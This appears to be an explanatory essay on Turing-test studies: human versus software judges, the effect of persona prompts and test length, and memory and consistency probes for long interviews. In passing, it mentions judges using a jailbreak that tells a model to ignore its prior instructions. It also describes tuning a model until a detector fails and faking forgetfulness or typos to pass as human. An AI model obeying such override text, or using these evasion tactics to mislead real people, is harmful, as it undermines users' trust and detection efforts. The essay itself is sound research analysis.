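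| The model that wrote the AI answers | Find the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |

When asked to find the machine's answer, people identified GPT-4's about three quarters of the time and GPT-5's about two thirds. When asked to find the human answer instead, they were right only about 55% of the time against GPT-5. Picking one answer also identifies the other, so it is odd that the wording mattered. Judges might do better if organisers asked them to find the machine.

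People found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, but it was hardly any better at the task. GPT-4 had already answered correctly 119 times out of 120, and GPT-5 did so every time. The main change was in the writing. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, while GPT-5's were about the same length but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many judges still treated length as a clue. So a machine can get closer to passing with almost no improvement in the ability the questions test.

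Correctness would also have been a clue to which answers came from people if Zhao and colleagues had left the wrong answers in. In the first set of stories, people gave fully correct answers only 295 times out of 400. A judge who saw one right answer and one wrong one would usually have been correct to guess that a person wrote the wrong one.

Yet a simple statistical model using twelve features of the writing, including length, punctuation and typing errors, separated GPT-5's answers from people's with about 92% accuracy. Human judges missed detectable differences, a possibility Hayes and Ford raised about any pass. The bet forbids judges to use computers, so a machine could win even if a small program could identify it almost every time.

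These were single written answers, though, and nobody had told the models to imitate people. A machine trying to pass could add typing errors and drop some commas. Judges in a conversation could also ask follow-up questions, which might reveal a difference in ability that one correct answer would not show.

The study also suggests that experience with AI can make judges better at recognising a machine without making them better at assessing it. When looking for the AI, people who often used chatbots did better against GPT-5 than those who rarely did, and they paid attention to punctuation and typing errors. Both answers were correct, so their advantage came from knowing how the model writes. If experts in a long test have the same advantage, they will catch more machines, some of them because of their punctuation.

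Asking judges for their reasons may not be enough to identify these cases. Zhao and colleagues compared the features that judges mentioned with those that predicted their choices. When people were looking for GPT-5's answers, the two overlapped no more than expected by chance. Organisers who want to know whether a machine failed for lack of ability should therefore also ask judges to point to a specific wrong answer, and check it against the transcript.

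## Whether more time and better judges catch more machines

Supporters of the long expert test expect longer sessions and better judges to expose machines that pass a short chat. Researchers have begun to vary both. The longest fixed session in the experiments below is 15 minutes, so the results don't show how machines would do in a two-hour test, but they help separate the effect of time from the effects of the model, its prompt and the judges.

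### From five minutes to fifteen

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight five-minute games, half as the judge and half as the human candidate. The judge typed to both candidates on a split screen and could end the game early. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes, and each candidate sent about four messages.

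The researchers then ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new online participants, who couldn't stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. ELIZA played again, as did Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same persona prompt. The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online judges, 5 minutes | Online judges, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
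| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

LLaMa is the only model that played with a persona at both lengths. Among online judges, its win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games. No students took part in the longer games, and including them lowers the five-minute rate to 56% (38% without the persona), the same as at 15 minutes.

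That drop may be chance. LLaMa played 139 short games and 151 long ones with online judges, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 2. Jones and Bergen would have needed about 450 games at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a real nine-point drop. ELIZA's fall from 27% to 17% is just as uncertain. Both drops are in the direction supporters of longer tests would predict.

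Jones and Bergen conclude that the models' conversational ability holds up over substantially longer interactions. They're right that judges still did no better than chance against LLaMa and GPT-5 after 15 minutes, but their data don't settle whether the extra ten minutes helped the judges at all.

Comparing shorter and longer games doesn't clearly show whether more time helps judges. In the five-minute study, judges in longer games were more accurate against LLaMa but less accurate against ELIZA. Since judges could stop when they liked, those who quickly recognized ELIZA as a machine may simply have ended their games sooner. When every game ran for the full 15 minutes, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

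### Thirty-six out of thirty-seven

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They put the judge and the human candidate in separate rooms and let the judge question both candidates with no time limit. Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to nearly 100%. Even 86% is far above the best result any of Jones and Bergen's groups had against a model with a persona, which was the students' 55% against LLaMa.

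The researchers also ran Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges got 16 of the 37 games right, about what they would have got by guessing. So GPT-4-Turbo failed both Turing's own standard and the 50% one.

The missing time limit seems unlikely to explain why Temtsin and colleagues' results differ from those of earlier studies, though both they and Rahimov and colleagues attribute the difference to it. Games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and half ended within 12. Most of these judges therefore took less than the 15 minutes that Jones and Bergen gave to judges who did no better than chance.

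Judges who took longer weren't significantly more accurate, either. This is only weak evidence that extra time doesn't help, because the judges chose when to stop. They had no reason to continue once they had spotted the machine, so the long games were mostly the ones that were difficult to decide. The games between a man and a woman averaged 24 minutes, presumably because they were harder.

The prompt is a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told the model to play a student at the university, but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and to make frequent grammatical errors, and few students chat like that. The prompt also asked the model to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the chat software added the pause, the speed of the replies could have revealed the machine.

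The nearest match in the five-minute study is GPT-4o without a persona, playing against students. Those judges picked the right candidate in 45 of 54 games (83%). In Restrepo Echavarría's small study, sessions lasted about seven minutes, and judges caught ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten. Judges apparently don't need long to catch an older model that is poorly disguised as a human.

### Changing everything at once

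Rahimov and colleagues compared a simple test with a stricter one, using the same model in both. In the simple test, people recruited online chatted with a single candidate for two minutes and said whether it was an AI. The stricter test had three parties, lasted five minutes, and added the quiz on the instructions and the bonus for correct verdicts, which doubled the basic pay of 50 cents.

| | Simple test | Stricter test |
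|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 28 of 41 correct (68%) | 27 of 29 correct (93%) |
| Persona prompt | 18 of 41 correct (44%) | 22 of 31 correct (71%) |

Accuracy rose by about 25 points with either prompt. Rahimov and colleagues take this as a sign that AI struggles to keep passing as human over time, but they changed the length, format, pay and screening together, and any of these could have caused the rise.

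The two columns also aren't on the same scale, because every candidate in the simple test was an AI, which the judges didn't know. A judge who couldn't tell people from machines but called 44% of candidates machines would score 44% in the simple test and 50% in the stricter one.

The model was also much smaller, since Llama 3.2 1B has about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the LLaMa model in the other study has 405 billion. It's perhaps more surprising that the smaller model still fooled nine of the 31 judges who had a human to compare it with and money at stake.

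Putting the three teams' tests of models with invented characters side by side shows how little they have in common.

| Test | Time | Machine | Character | Bonus for a correct verdict | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | Up to 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Introvert who uses slang | No | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Introvert who uses slang | No | 44% |
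| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5 | Introvert who uses slang | No | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit (average 14 minutes) | GPT-4-Turbo | Student who writes formally | No | 97% |
| Rahimov and colleagues, simple | 2 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B | Sarcastic person who makes typos | No | 44% |
| Rahimov and colleagues, stricter | 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B | Sarcastic person who makes typos | Yes | 71% |

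No two teams used the same model or prompt, so a comparison between teams can't isolate the effect of time. Comparisons within a team are safer. Adding a persona raised the larger LLaMa's win rate by 18 points. Switching from student judges to online judges, while keeping the persona, raised it by 19 points. Tripling the time lowered it by at most nine points in the observed figures, and perhaps not at all.

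At the test lengths tried so far, the prompt and the judges seem to matter more than the time allowed. The students had no relevant expertise. They may have done better than the online judges because they could ask foils about campus life and current slang, and because they asked more logic and maths questions. But they did better with nearly every line of questioning, including those both groups used, and nobody has explained why.

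### What judges ask and what they notice

More time can improve an interrogation only if the judge has useful questions left to ask. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. In 19%, they asked whether the candidate was human.

The judges with the best record typed gibberish or used a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as one telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges tried these tactics. Jones and Bergen caution that the tactics themselves may not have helped, since the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

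Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least effective, which is evidence against Kapor's view. Jones and Bergen attribute the models' success to how much people have written about such experiences. But the judges were ordinary people with a few minutes each, and they may have asked only for descriptions of a kind everyone has read.

Judges mostly cited style to explain their verdicts. The most common reasons were the candidate's language (27%), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many judges reported only a feeling. How a candidate handled questions, for example by always asking one back, was among the more reliable reasons.

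In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones tested whether judges are more accurate when they ask the questions themselves. In 616 two-party games, students questioned either a person or a machine for up to five minutes. Fifty other students from the same pool then each judged 50 of the games from the transcripts. The questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

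The case for open-ended questioning depends on judges following up weak answers, which someone reading a transcript can't do. These judges could follow up, but doing so gained them at most a few points. Rathi and colleagues offer two explanations. The judges may not have known which questions would help, and training might fix that. Or the models may have been good enough that a few minutes of questions rarely exposed them.

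In one of their transcripts, a judge was 100% confident that a human candidate was an AI, partly because the judge thought no real person would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner. In another, a judge was equally certain that GPT-4o was human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob". Two more hours might have corrected either mistake, but a judge who feels certain after five minutes may stop testing and just chat for the rest of the time.

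### Does it help to know about AI?

People who say they know a lot about AI are no better at telling machines from humans than anyone else. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots, and neither answer consistently predicted accuracy in five-minute or 15-minute tests. Rathi and colleagues found the same among their transcript readers, who also didn't improve over 50 transcripts, though nobody had told them which of their verdicts were wrong.

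A test of written articles gave almost the opposite result. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed people 300 nonfiction articles, half from newspapers and magazines and half written by AI models from the same headlines. Four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing. They felt nearly as confident as the experts, who frequently used language models for writing.

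The experts were five people who regularly used language models in writing or editing work. On the first 60 articles, they correctly identified 93% of the AI-written ones and mistook about 4% of the human-written ones for AI. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

The researchers recruited the other four experts after one person with this background did almost perfectly in a pilot. All four also did well, so the experts weren't just a few people from a large group who happened to get high scores. Their most common clue was words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and the second most common was formulaic structure. Non-experts mistakenly treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human author.

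These results are compatible if spotting machines depends on long practice with model-written text rather than general knowledge of AI. A survey question about how much someone knows would not measure that skill. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's short written answers, which fits this explanation.

The material also differed. An article of several hundred words, in the neutral style typical of models, gives a reader much more evidence than four chat messages in slang. A longer interview would close part of that gap by producing more text, but a persona prompt would still remove some clues, because a character who writes "hbu" would rarely use stock model phrases such as "a testament to".

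One of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only five of 30 by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a human, the same expert caught none of 30. Russell and colleagues think this person relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Expertise gained on one generation of models may mislead a judge about the next, and a judge's CV won't show whether it will.

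The choice of experts matters for a panel as small as the one in Kapor and Kurzweil's bet. Suppose three of these experts served as its judges, recognised the machine as often as they recognised the humanised o1-pro articles, and erred independently. If the three were the expert who caught none and the two who caught 90% and 87%, the machine would fool at least two of them about 22% of the time. Replacing the expert who caught none with the colleague who caught all 30 would cut the figure to about 1%. A committee could reduce the risk by testing possible judges on conversations with recent models before appointing them.

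Whether this skill carries over to live conversation is uncertain. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and small language models into three-minute group chats of four. The 13 of 17 people who came from computing were 73% accurate at telling people from models. But the models wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which must have made them easier to identify. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, bonuses and practice with feedback among the changes researchers should try next.

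### What software finds in the same five minutes

Judges might need more time because a five-minute chat doesn't contain enough evidence. Giving the same transcripts to a better judge can test this. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various programs on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute study. The programs had to pick which conversation in each pair was with a human.

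| Judge | All pairs | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, beat them all with 89%, and the persona prompt made little difference to its score. It works roughly by checking how predictable the words would be to a language model, and slang evidently doesn't hide that predictability. But it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA doesn't write like a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

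A few minutes of chat therefore contained enough evidence to identify the machine in nearly nine games out of ten, but the people who asked the questions mostly missed that evidence. For these models at least, lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relation between conversation length and accuracy.

Newer models seem to be better judges than older ones. In a study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o read single transcripts and was right only 49% of the time. It called 81% of candidates human and did worse on longer transcripts. Part of the improvement in newer models may come from familiarity. Hager and colleagues note that the best language-model judges came out later than the models they judged and may have seen similar text in training.

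It's less clear what this means for a long expert test. GPTZero couldn't serve as a judge under the bet's rules, but a company preparing for the bet could run the detector on its own model and train the model until GPTZero could no longer identify it. Like the statistical model that Zhao and colleagues used, GPTZero identifies a machine by its writing, not by what it can't do.

### Stretching the curve to two hours

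With no two-hour results to go on, it's tempting to extrapolate from five minutes. The simplest way is to suppose that a judge starts out guessing and, in every minute, has the same small chance of finding something that gives the machine away for good. The machine's win rate then falls by the same proportion each minute:

win rate = 0.5 × exp(−rate × minutes)

Without a persona, LLaMa won 38% of its five-minute games. This gives a rate of about 0.055 giveaways per minute, or one every 18 minutes on average. At that rate, each additional five minutes multiplies the win rate by 0.76, so LLaMa would win 22% of 15-minute games and 0.07% of two-hour games, or about one in 1,450.

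With a persona prompt, LLaMa won 56% of the time. No positive rate in the formula fits a win rate above 50%, and the negative rate that does fit predicts a win rate of 760% after two hours. The closest sensible fit is a rate of zero, which means the judges learn nothing however long they talk. The formula therefore implies that, given enough time, judges would almost certainly identify the model with one prompt but do no better than chance when the prompt is slightly longer.

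Neither forecast is reliable, partly because the formula turns small differences at five minutes into enormous ones at two hours. LLaMa without a persona won 47% of its five-minute games against online judges and 26% against students. From these rates, the formula gives win rates at two hours of about 12% and about one in nine million.

The formula also assumes that every judge has the same chance of catching the machine. Suppose instead that 24% of judges recognise it at once and the rest never do. The machine then wins half of the remaining 76% of games, or 38% overall, whether games last five minutes or two hours. A single measurement can't distinguish this from steady decay. We can check only ELIZA, which started well below 50% and played at both five and 15 minutes. It won 27% of its five-minute games with online judges, so the formula predicts 8% at 15 minutes, but it won 17%. We would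 expect this if some judges are much slower than others, though with 73 short games and 95 long ones it could partly be luck.

Online judges picked LLaMa with the persona as the human 65% of the time after five minutes. Judges who had learned nothing would pick it half the time, so what these judges learned early on misled them. More time might correct this. If the fall from 65% to 56% was real and continued at the same proportional rate, LLaMa would win about 11% of games at two hours. If the fall was due to chance, LLaMa might keep winning more than half.

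The chance that a judge exposes the machine in any given minute may change during the conversation. It could fall as the judge tires and runs out of ideas. It could also rise sharply, because some failures can happen only in a long conversation, such as contradicting a statement made an hour earlier. Avoiding such contradictions depends on the model's memory rather than its conversational style.

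An organiser could measure how judges' accuracy changes with time by running two-hour games with one model and one prompt, and asking each judge for a provisional verdict every ten minutes. That would give 12 measurements per game instead of one. Since writing down a guess might make judges stick to it, some should give only a final verdict, for comparison.

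## What hours of questioning ask of memory, consistency and learning

In 2014 Kurzweil found within a few minutes that Goostman couldn't remember what he had just told it. Kurzweil said that he lived in the capital of the United States, then that he lived in the capital of the country that put a man on the moon. He then said he lived in the capital of the country that built the Great Wall. A person would probably have asked how he could live in both Washington and Beijing. Goostman answered, "Tell me more about Capital." When he later protested that he had already told it where he lived, it suggested that malicious robots had erased his memory.

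Current language models rarely fail so quickly, so a judge has to make the task harder. The judge can wait an hour before asking about an earlier detail, collect facts about the candidate's life and look for contradictions, or teach the candidate something new and see whether it can use it later. These methods take time, so organisers have a reason to run a long test even if extra minutes of ordinary chat don't help judges much.

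### A month of chat in one window

A language model can use an earlier part of a conversation only if that part is in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. At 40 words a minute, a two-hour interview is 4,800 words, or about 6,400 tokens, and an eight-hour day is 19,200 words, or about 25,600 tokens.

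Context windows in late 2026 are far larger than that. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for every current Claude model, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Gemini also comes with a million as standard, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*.

A two-hour interview would therefore take up less than 1% of the window, and a million tokens would hold 39 eight-hour days of chat. The number of days depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic puts a million tokens at about 555,000 words on its newer models, which comes to 29 days. Private reasoning could use up the space faster. If a model wrote ten tokens of reasoning for every token it typed, and its software kept all of them, a million tokens would last six and a half days, which is still more than enough for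 the bet.

A model that can fit a whole conversation in its context window may still use it poorly. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Those models are now old, and Google claims that Gemini retrieves information from its window more than 99% of the time, but finding a stated fact is the easiest task a judge could set.

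### Recalling a detail from an hour ago

Suppose the judge mentions ten minutes into the test that they burned a thumb on a lasagne dish because the cat jumped onto the counter. The conversation moves on to politics and holidays. An hour later the judge apologises for typing slowly and asks whether the candidate can guess why. An attentive person might well think of the thumb. The question doesn't mention burns, cats or lasagne, so a program that searched the conversation for matching words would probably miss the connection.

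Early tests of conversational memory used single short sessions, while newer ones use long histories, according to *MemOps* (2026). LongMemEval is the best known of the newer tests. Its standard version has 500 questions, each about a history of some 40 chat sessions and 115,000 tokens, according to *DeferMem* (2026). Each history is equivalent to about four and a half eight-hour days of typed chat, or 18 two-hour interviews. A larger version has about 1.5 million tokens per history, equivalent to nearly two months of typed chat at eight hours a day.

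The questions in LongMemEval test five abilities:

- finding a fact that someone stated
- combining facts from different sessions
- working out when things happened
- noticing that a fact has changed
- declining to answer when the conversation doesn't contain the answer

Kurzweil's sudden move to Beijing tested whether Goostman would notice a change. A judge can test whether a machine recognizes that it was never told something by asking, "What did I say my sister does for a living?" without having mentioned a sister.

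*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published LongMemEval scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%. A memory system is software that saves parts of a conversation and looks them up when the model needs them, which helps when the full history is too long or too expensive for the model to reread. A machine built for a two-hour test does not need one, because the whole interview would fit in its context window many times over. These scores therefore probably understate how well a leading model would remember an interview. *Memanto* (2026) notes a related problem with the benchmarks: as context windows grow, the scores depend more on how well the underlying model reasons than on the memory system.

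Strong models also seem to cope better than weak ones as a conversation develops. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well seven models used earlier evidence in three states of a conversation, including after software had condensed the older part. GPT-5 based its answers on the right evidence in all three states for 76 of 100 questions. The smaller open models varied much more, with a loss of 43% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 98% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Condensing the conversation sometimes helped. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 26 questions deep into the conversation but recovered on them after the condensing, perhaps because the condensed version made the evidence accessible again.

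A judge can make recall harder by asking for something that depends on several remarks. Over an afternoon, the judge might mention a broken oven, a vegetarian flatmate and a friend who can't eat nuts, then ask what to cook for the three of them on Friday. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) contains 1,717 tasks of roughly this kind, with histories of 80,000 to 220,000 tokens that include misleading sessions, which share words with the relevant ones but have nothing to do with the request. Memory systems that did well on factual recall didn't reliably do well on these tasks. Even when a system found the right passages, it often failed to combine them or relied on a misleading session instead. These results, too, come from lookup software, so they are better evidence of where a judge should probe than of how a leading model would perform with the full interview in its context.

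### When perfect recall gives the machine away

People forget a lot of what they hear in two hours, and they tend to remember the gist but not the wording. If a foil has an independent 60% chance of remembering each of 20 passing details, the chance of remembering all 20 is about one in 27,000, so a candidate with a perfect score would look very much like a machine.

The foil could also have scrolled up, since the earlier conversation may still be on the screen in a typed test. The bet's general rules don't cover whether foils may reread it, so the committee would have to decide. The judge learns little from a candidate's recall of a detail if foils can scroll back, because both candidates have the full text. Otherwise, the machine has to pretend to forget details to pass as human.

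Pretending to forget is harder than faking an occasional typing error. The machine has to appear to forget what a person would forget, such as the name of a restaurant, while still remembering that the judge's father recently died. It also has to keep an accurate record of everything it has claimed to forget, so that it doesn't use those details later.

### Keeping an invented life straight

A machine with an invented life history has to keep it consistent. Suppose a candidate says early on that it has a brother three years older. Forty minutes later it mentions that the family moved to Bristol when it was nine. Near the end, the judge asks how the brother felt about the move. He must have been about twelve, so he would already have started secondary school in England. If the candidate says that the two of them walked to their new primary school together, its answer conflicts with what it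 said earlier.

Extra time helps the judge more with this probe than with most others, because each new answer can contradict any earlier one. A five-minute interview has room for about three answers, which form three pairs that could conflict. A two-hour interview has room for about 80 answers, which form 3,160 pairs. It is 24 times longer but offers about a thousand times as many chances for a contradiction. Most of those pairs are about unrelated things, so the judge should keep returning to the same few people and places.

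A builder can write the model's life story in advance. A 30,000-word biography would take up only 4% of a million-token context window. But a persistent judge will soon ask about something the biography doesn't cover, such as the name of the brother's best friend. The model then has to make up an answer and stick to it for the rest of the interview.

Some memory systems are bad at this. LongMemEval has separate questions about what the user said and what the assistant said (*RecMem*, 2026). The table gives the results that *MemReader* (2026) reports for four open-source systems.

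| Memory system | Details the user gave | Details the assistant gave | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRIX | 73% | 64% | 43% |
| Zep | 93% | 75% | 64% |
| Mem0 | 83% | 27% | 66% |
| Memobase | 93% | 23% | 72% |

Of the four systems, Memobase had the best overall score but the worst memory for the assistant's own statements. Its designers presumably expected people to want an assistant that remembers details about their lives. A machine that relied on such a system in a Turing test might remember what the judge said about their childhood but forget what it had made up about its own. Keeping the full conversation in the context window avoids this problem.

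The bet also makes consistency harder by having three judges interview the computer for two hours each. If the builder runs three separate conversations, the model may invent a different brother in each. The committee could let judges read one another's transcripts before they vote to catch such contradictions, and the builder could respond by sharing notes between the conversations. Comparing transcripts might also cause trouble for human foils who made up a life, but not for those who told the truth.

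A machine can also stop sounding like its character even when it keeps its facts straight. Kurzweil seems to think this remains a weakness. In his 2025 interview with TWiT, he named a consistent personality as one of the things machines couldn't quite manage yet, adding, "We're getting there." One reason a character might drift is that the persona prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads. A 300-word prompt makes up most of that text at the start of an interview but only about 6% after two hours. The builder can counter this by repeating the prompt before every reply. GPT-5 with a persona still won 59% of the 15-minute games, so any drift in that period didn't help judges much, but a two-hour interview is eight times as long.

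The model's own replies may also pull it off course, because they become part of what it reads before writing the next one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured this effect on practical tasks rather than characters. They gave five models tasks in instalments, then replaced all of each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong.

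Some of those changes were probably due to chance. When the researchers picked 60 cases where editing a single reply had made a large difference and ran each three times, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's earlier words can both help and mislead it. Deleting them all would remove the useful ones too, and a machine posing as a person can't disown what it has said, because the judge has read it.

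People also mix up dates and tell the same story differently on different days, so one inconsistency is weak evidence. The judge may learn more by pointing it out. A foil who has told the truth usually knows which version is correct and may explain how the mistake arose, though a capable machine could invent an explanation. The judge can also falsely claim that the candidate described their brother as younger. Most people would object. A model that apologised and accepted the false version would be easier to catch than one that only got a date wrong.

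### Teaching the candidate a game

The third probe tests whether the candidate can learn. Suppose the judge makes up a game in which players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile. A player can't take the number the opponent just took, and a player with no legal move loses. An hour later, the judge suggests a round with six counters, takes one and asks for the candidate's move.

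The candidate can't take one counter and leave four here, though that would be the winning reply in the familiar version of the game, which has no rule against copying. If the candidate takes two, the judge takes the last three, and if it takes three, the judge takes the last two. A candidate that has learned the game will see that it has lost, while one that takes a single counter has gone back to playing by the familiar rules.

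A human foil could easily make the same mistake, so the first error proves little. The judge should point out the rule and play several more rounds. A player who is learning should stop making the illegal move and begin to see which positions are lost.

How the judge explains the rules also matters, because language models do worse when they receive information in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as programming, database queries and school maths. The models received the information either all in one message or from another model, which played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score fell from 90% with a single message to 65% when the information came in pieces. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named this one of its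 outstanding papers.

In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so a model that answers at this point will say three hours. The next message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which means Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, guessed at missing details and then relied too heavily on their first attempt. The models' best performance fell only a little, but their results varied much more from one run to the next.

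A judge can set the same trap by explaining a game one rule at a time, with some chat and a practice move between rules. The judge could hold back the rule against copying until the candidate has proposed a strategy.

### How much of the loss remains

Newer models still do worse when information arrives in pieces, though the loss has shrunk. Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss fell from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. (These percentages measure the loss relative to the starting score, whereas the fall from 90% to 65% is 25 points.)

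Li and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on 627 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 14 points on average, Grok 4.5 lost 16, GPT-4o 19, DeepSeek V3.2 21 and Qwen3-14B 22. Grok scored highest when it was given everything at once but lost more than Luna when it wasn't. A builder who relied on ordinary benchmark scores might therefore choose the wrong model for a long interview. The comparison didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

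Scores also fell in real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on patients' opening questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, which could explain some of the drop.

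Researchers disagree about what the loss means. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. On this account, larger models won't solve the problem, but adding a second model that turns vague messages into explicit instructions greatly reduces it. This is a fair defence of the models' problem-solving, but a weaker one in a Turing test, where the judge is looking for ordinary human abilities such as working out what someone means from an incomplete remark.

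The builder could also make such a repair without the judge noticing. Before each reply, the machine's software might rewrite everything the judge has said so far as a single clear message for the model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that this could fully recover the loss for some systems that look up documents before answering. At least one model in that study kept nearly all its single-message performance without help, so the loss isn't inevitable in language models.

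These experiments compare models with themselves, but a judge has to compare a machine with a person. Suppose the human foil gets 90% of the judge's small learning tasks right and the machine gets 65%. A judge who sets ten tasks and picks the better scorer as the human, tossing a coin if they tie, will be right about 91% of the time. If the machine gets 76% right, which makes the gap about as large as Luna's loss, the judge will be right 79% of the time. Ten short tasks fit into two hours. But the calculation assumes a very good foil, and many people would do badly at database queries or would also answer the snowball problem too soon, so the judge needs tasks that most people find easy even when the instructions arrive in pieces.

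### Notes or lasting change?

A person who learns a game on Monday and practises all week will play better on Friday without rereading the rules. An ordinary language model can't improve this way because its parameters stay fixed during a conversation. Anything new it learns is held either in the context window or in notes that its software saves for later. Learning that changes the model itself over time is called continual learning, and people disagree about whether machines need it to match human ability.

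One view is that a long context window and good notes can substitute for continual learning. Anthropic offers some support for this in its announcement of Claude Fable 5. When the model played *Slay the Spire*, a single-player card game, Anthropic let it save notes to files and read them later. The files improved its play three times as much as they improved the play of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The ability to learn from one's own notes can evidently grow without continual learning. But *Slay the Spire* is popular, and Fable's training data may have included a lot about it, so a task invented by the judge would be a cleaner test.

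The opposing view is that notes can hold only what their writer can put into words. Kapor made the same complaint about books. Someone who has played a game fifty times often sees a good move at once and can't explain how. Notes on those fifty games might contain useful rules of thumb but leave out whatever lets the player recognise the move. A full record of the games would preserve more, because a model can pick up patterns in it that nobody has described, but the record has to fit in the model's context window.

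The weak results on UTILMEM also count against relying on notes, since systems that found the right passages often couldn't use them. *Beyond Recall* makes a similar point about getting to know someone. Every answer in LongMemEval is a fact somebody stated, so a system can score well without learning how a particular person thinks. After two hours of conversation, an attentive foil should have some idea of what the judge would do in a new situation, so the judge could test a system by describing one near the end of the interview and asking for a prediction.

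*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether stored records can give a program that works on websites the knowledge of an experienced colleague, such as how a site behaves, which procedures work and what tends to go wrong. The smaller version contains 25 million tokens of records and the larger 115 million. At the pace of typed chat, 25 million tokens would take 977 eight-hour days, or about four years of working days. No current context window could hold that much, so a machine would have to select what to keep.

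A Turing test lasting several days would fall far short of that scale. Five eight-hour days of chat produce 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of a million-token context window, so the machine could reread every word before each reply. If it answered well on the fifth day, the judge couldn't tell whether it had learned anything permanently, because a model with fixed parameters and a complete record might do as well as one whose parameters had changed.

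Adding reading to the test would fill the window sooner. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 115,000 words, or 154,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day. A machine given the same books would fill its window on the seventh day and would then have to discard or summarise some of the text. The judge could ask about what it had dropped, but by then the foil would have forgotten most of the details too, so recall alone wouldn't distinguish the machine from the foil.

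It is better to test how the candidates improve with practice. On Monday the judge might teach both of them a small invented language, then hold part of each day's conversation in it. The human foil will probably be slow at first, then make fewer mistakes as the week goes on and stop consulting the word list. A machine might be fluent within minutes, which would identify it as the machine without revealing any weakness. If it instead repeated the same mistake every morning despite being corrected the day before, the judge would have found a gap in its ability to learn. A two-hour test could hardly reveal that gap, because even a person has little time to build a skill in two hours.

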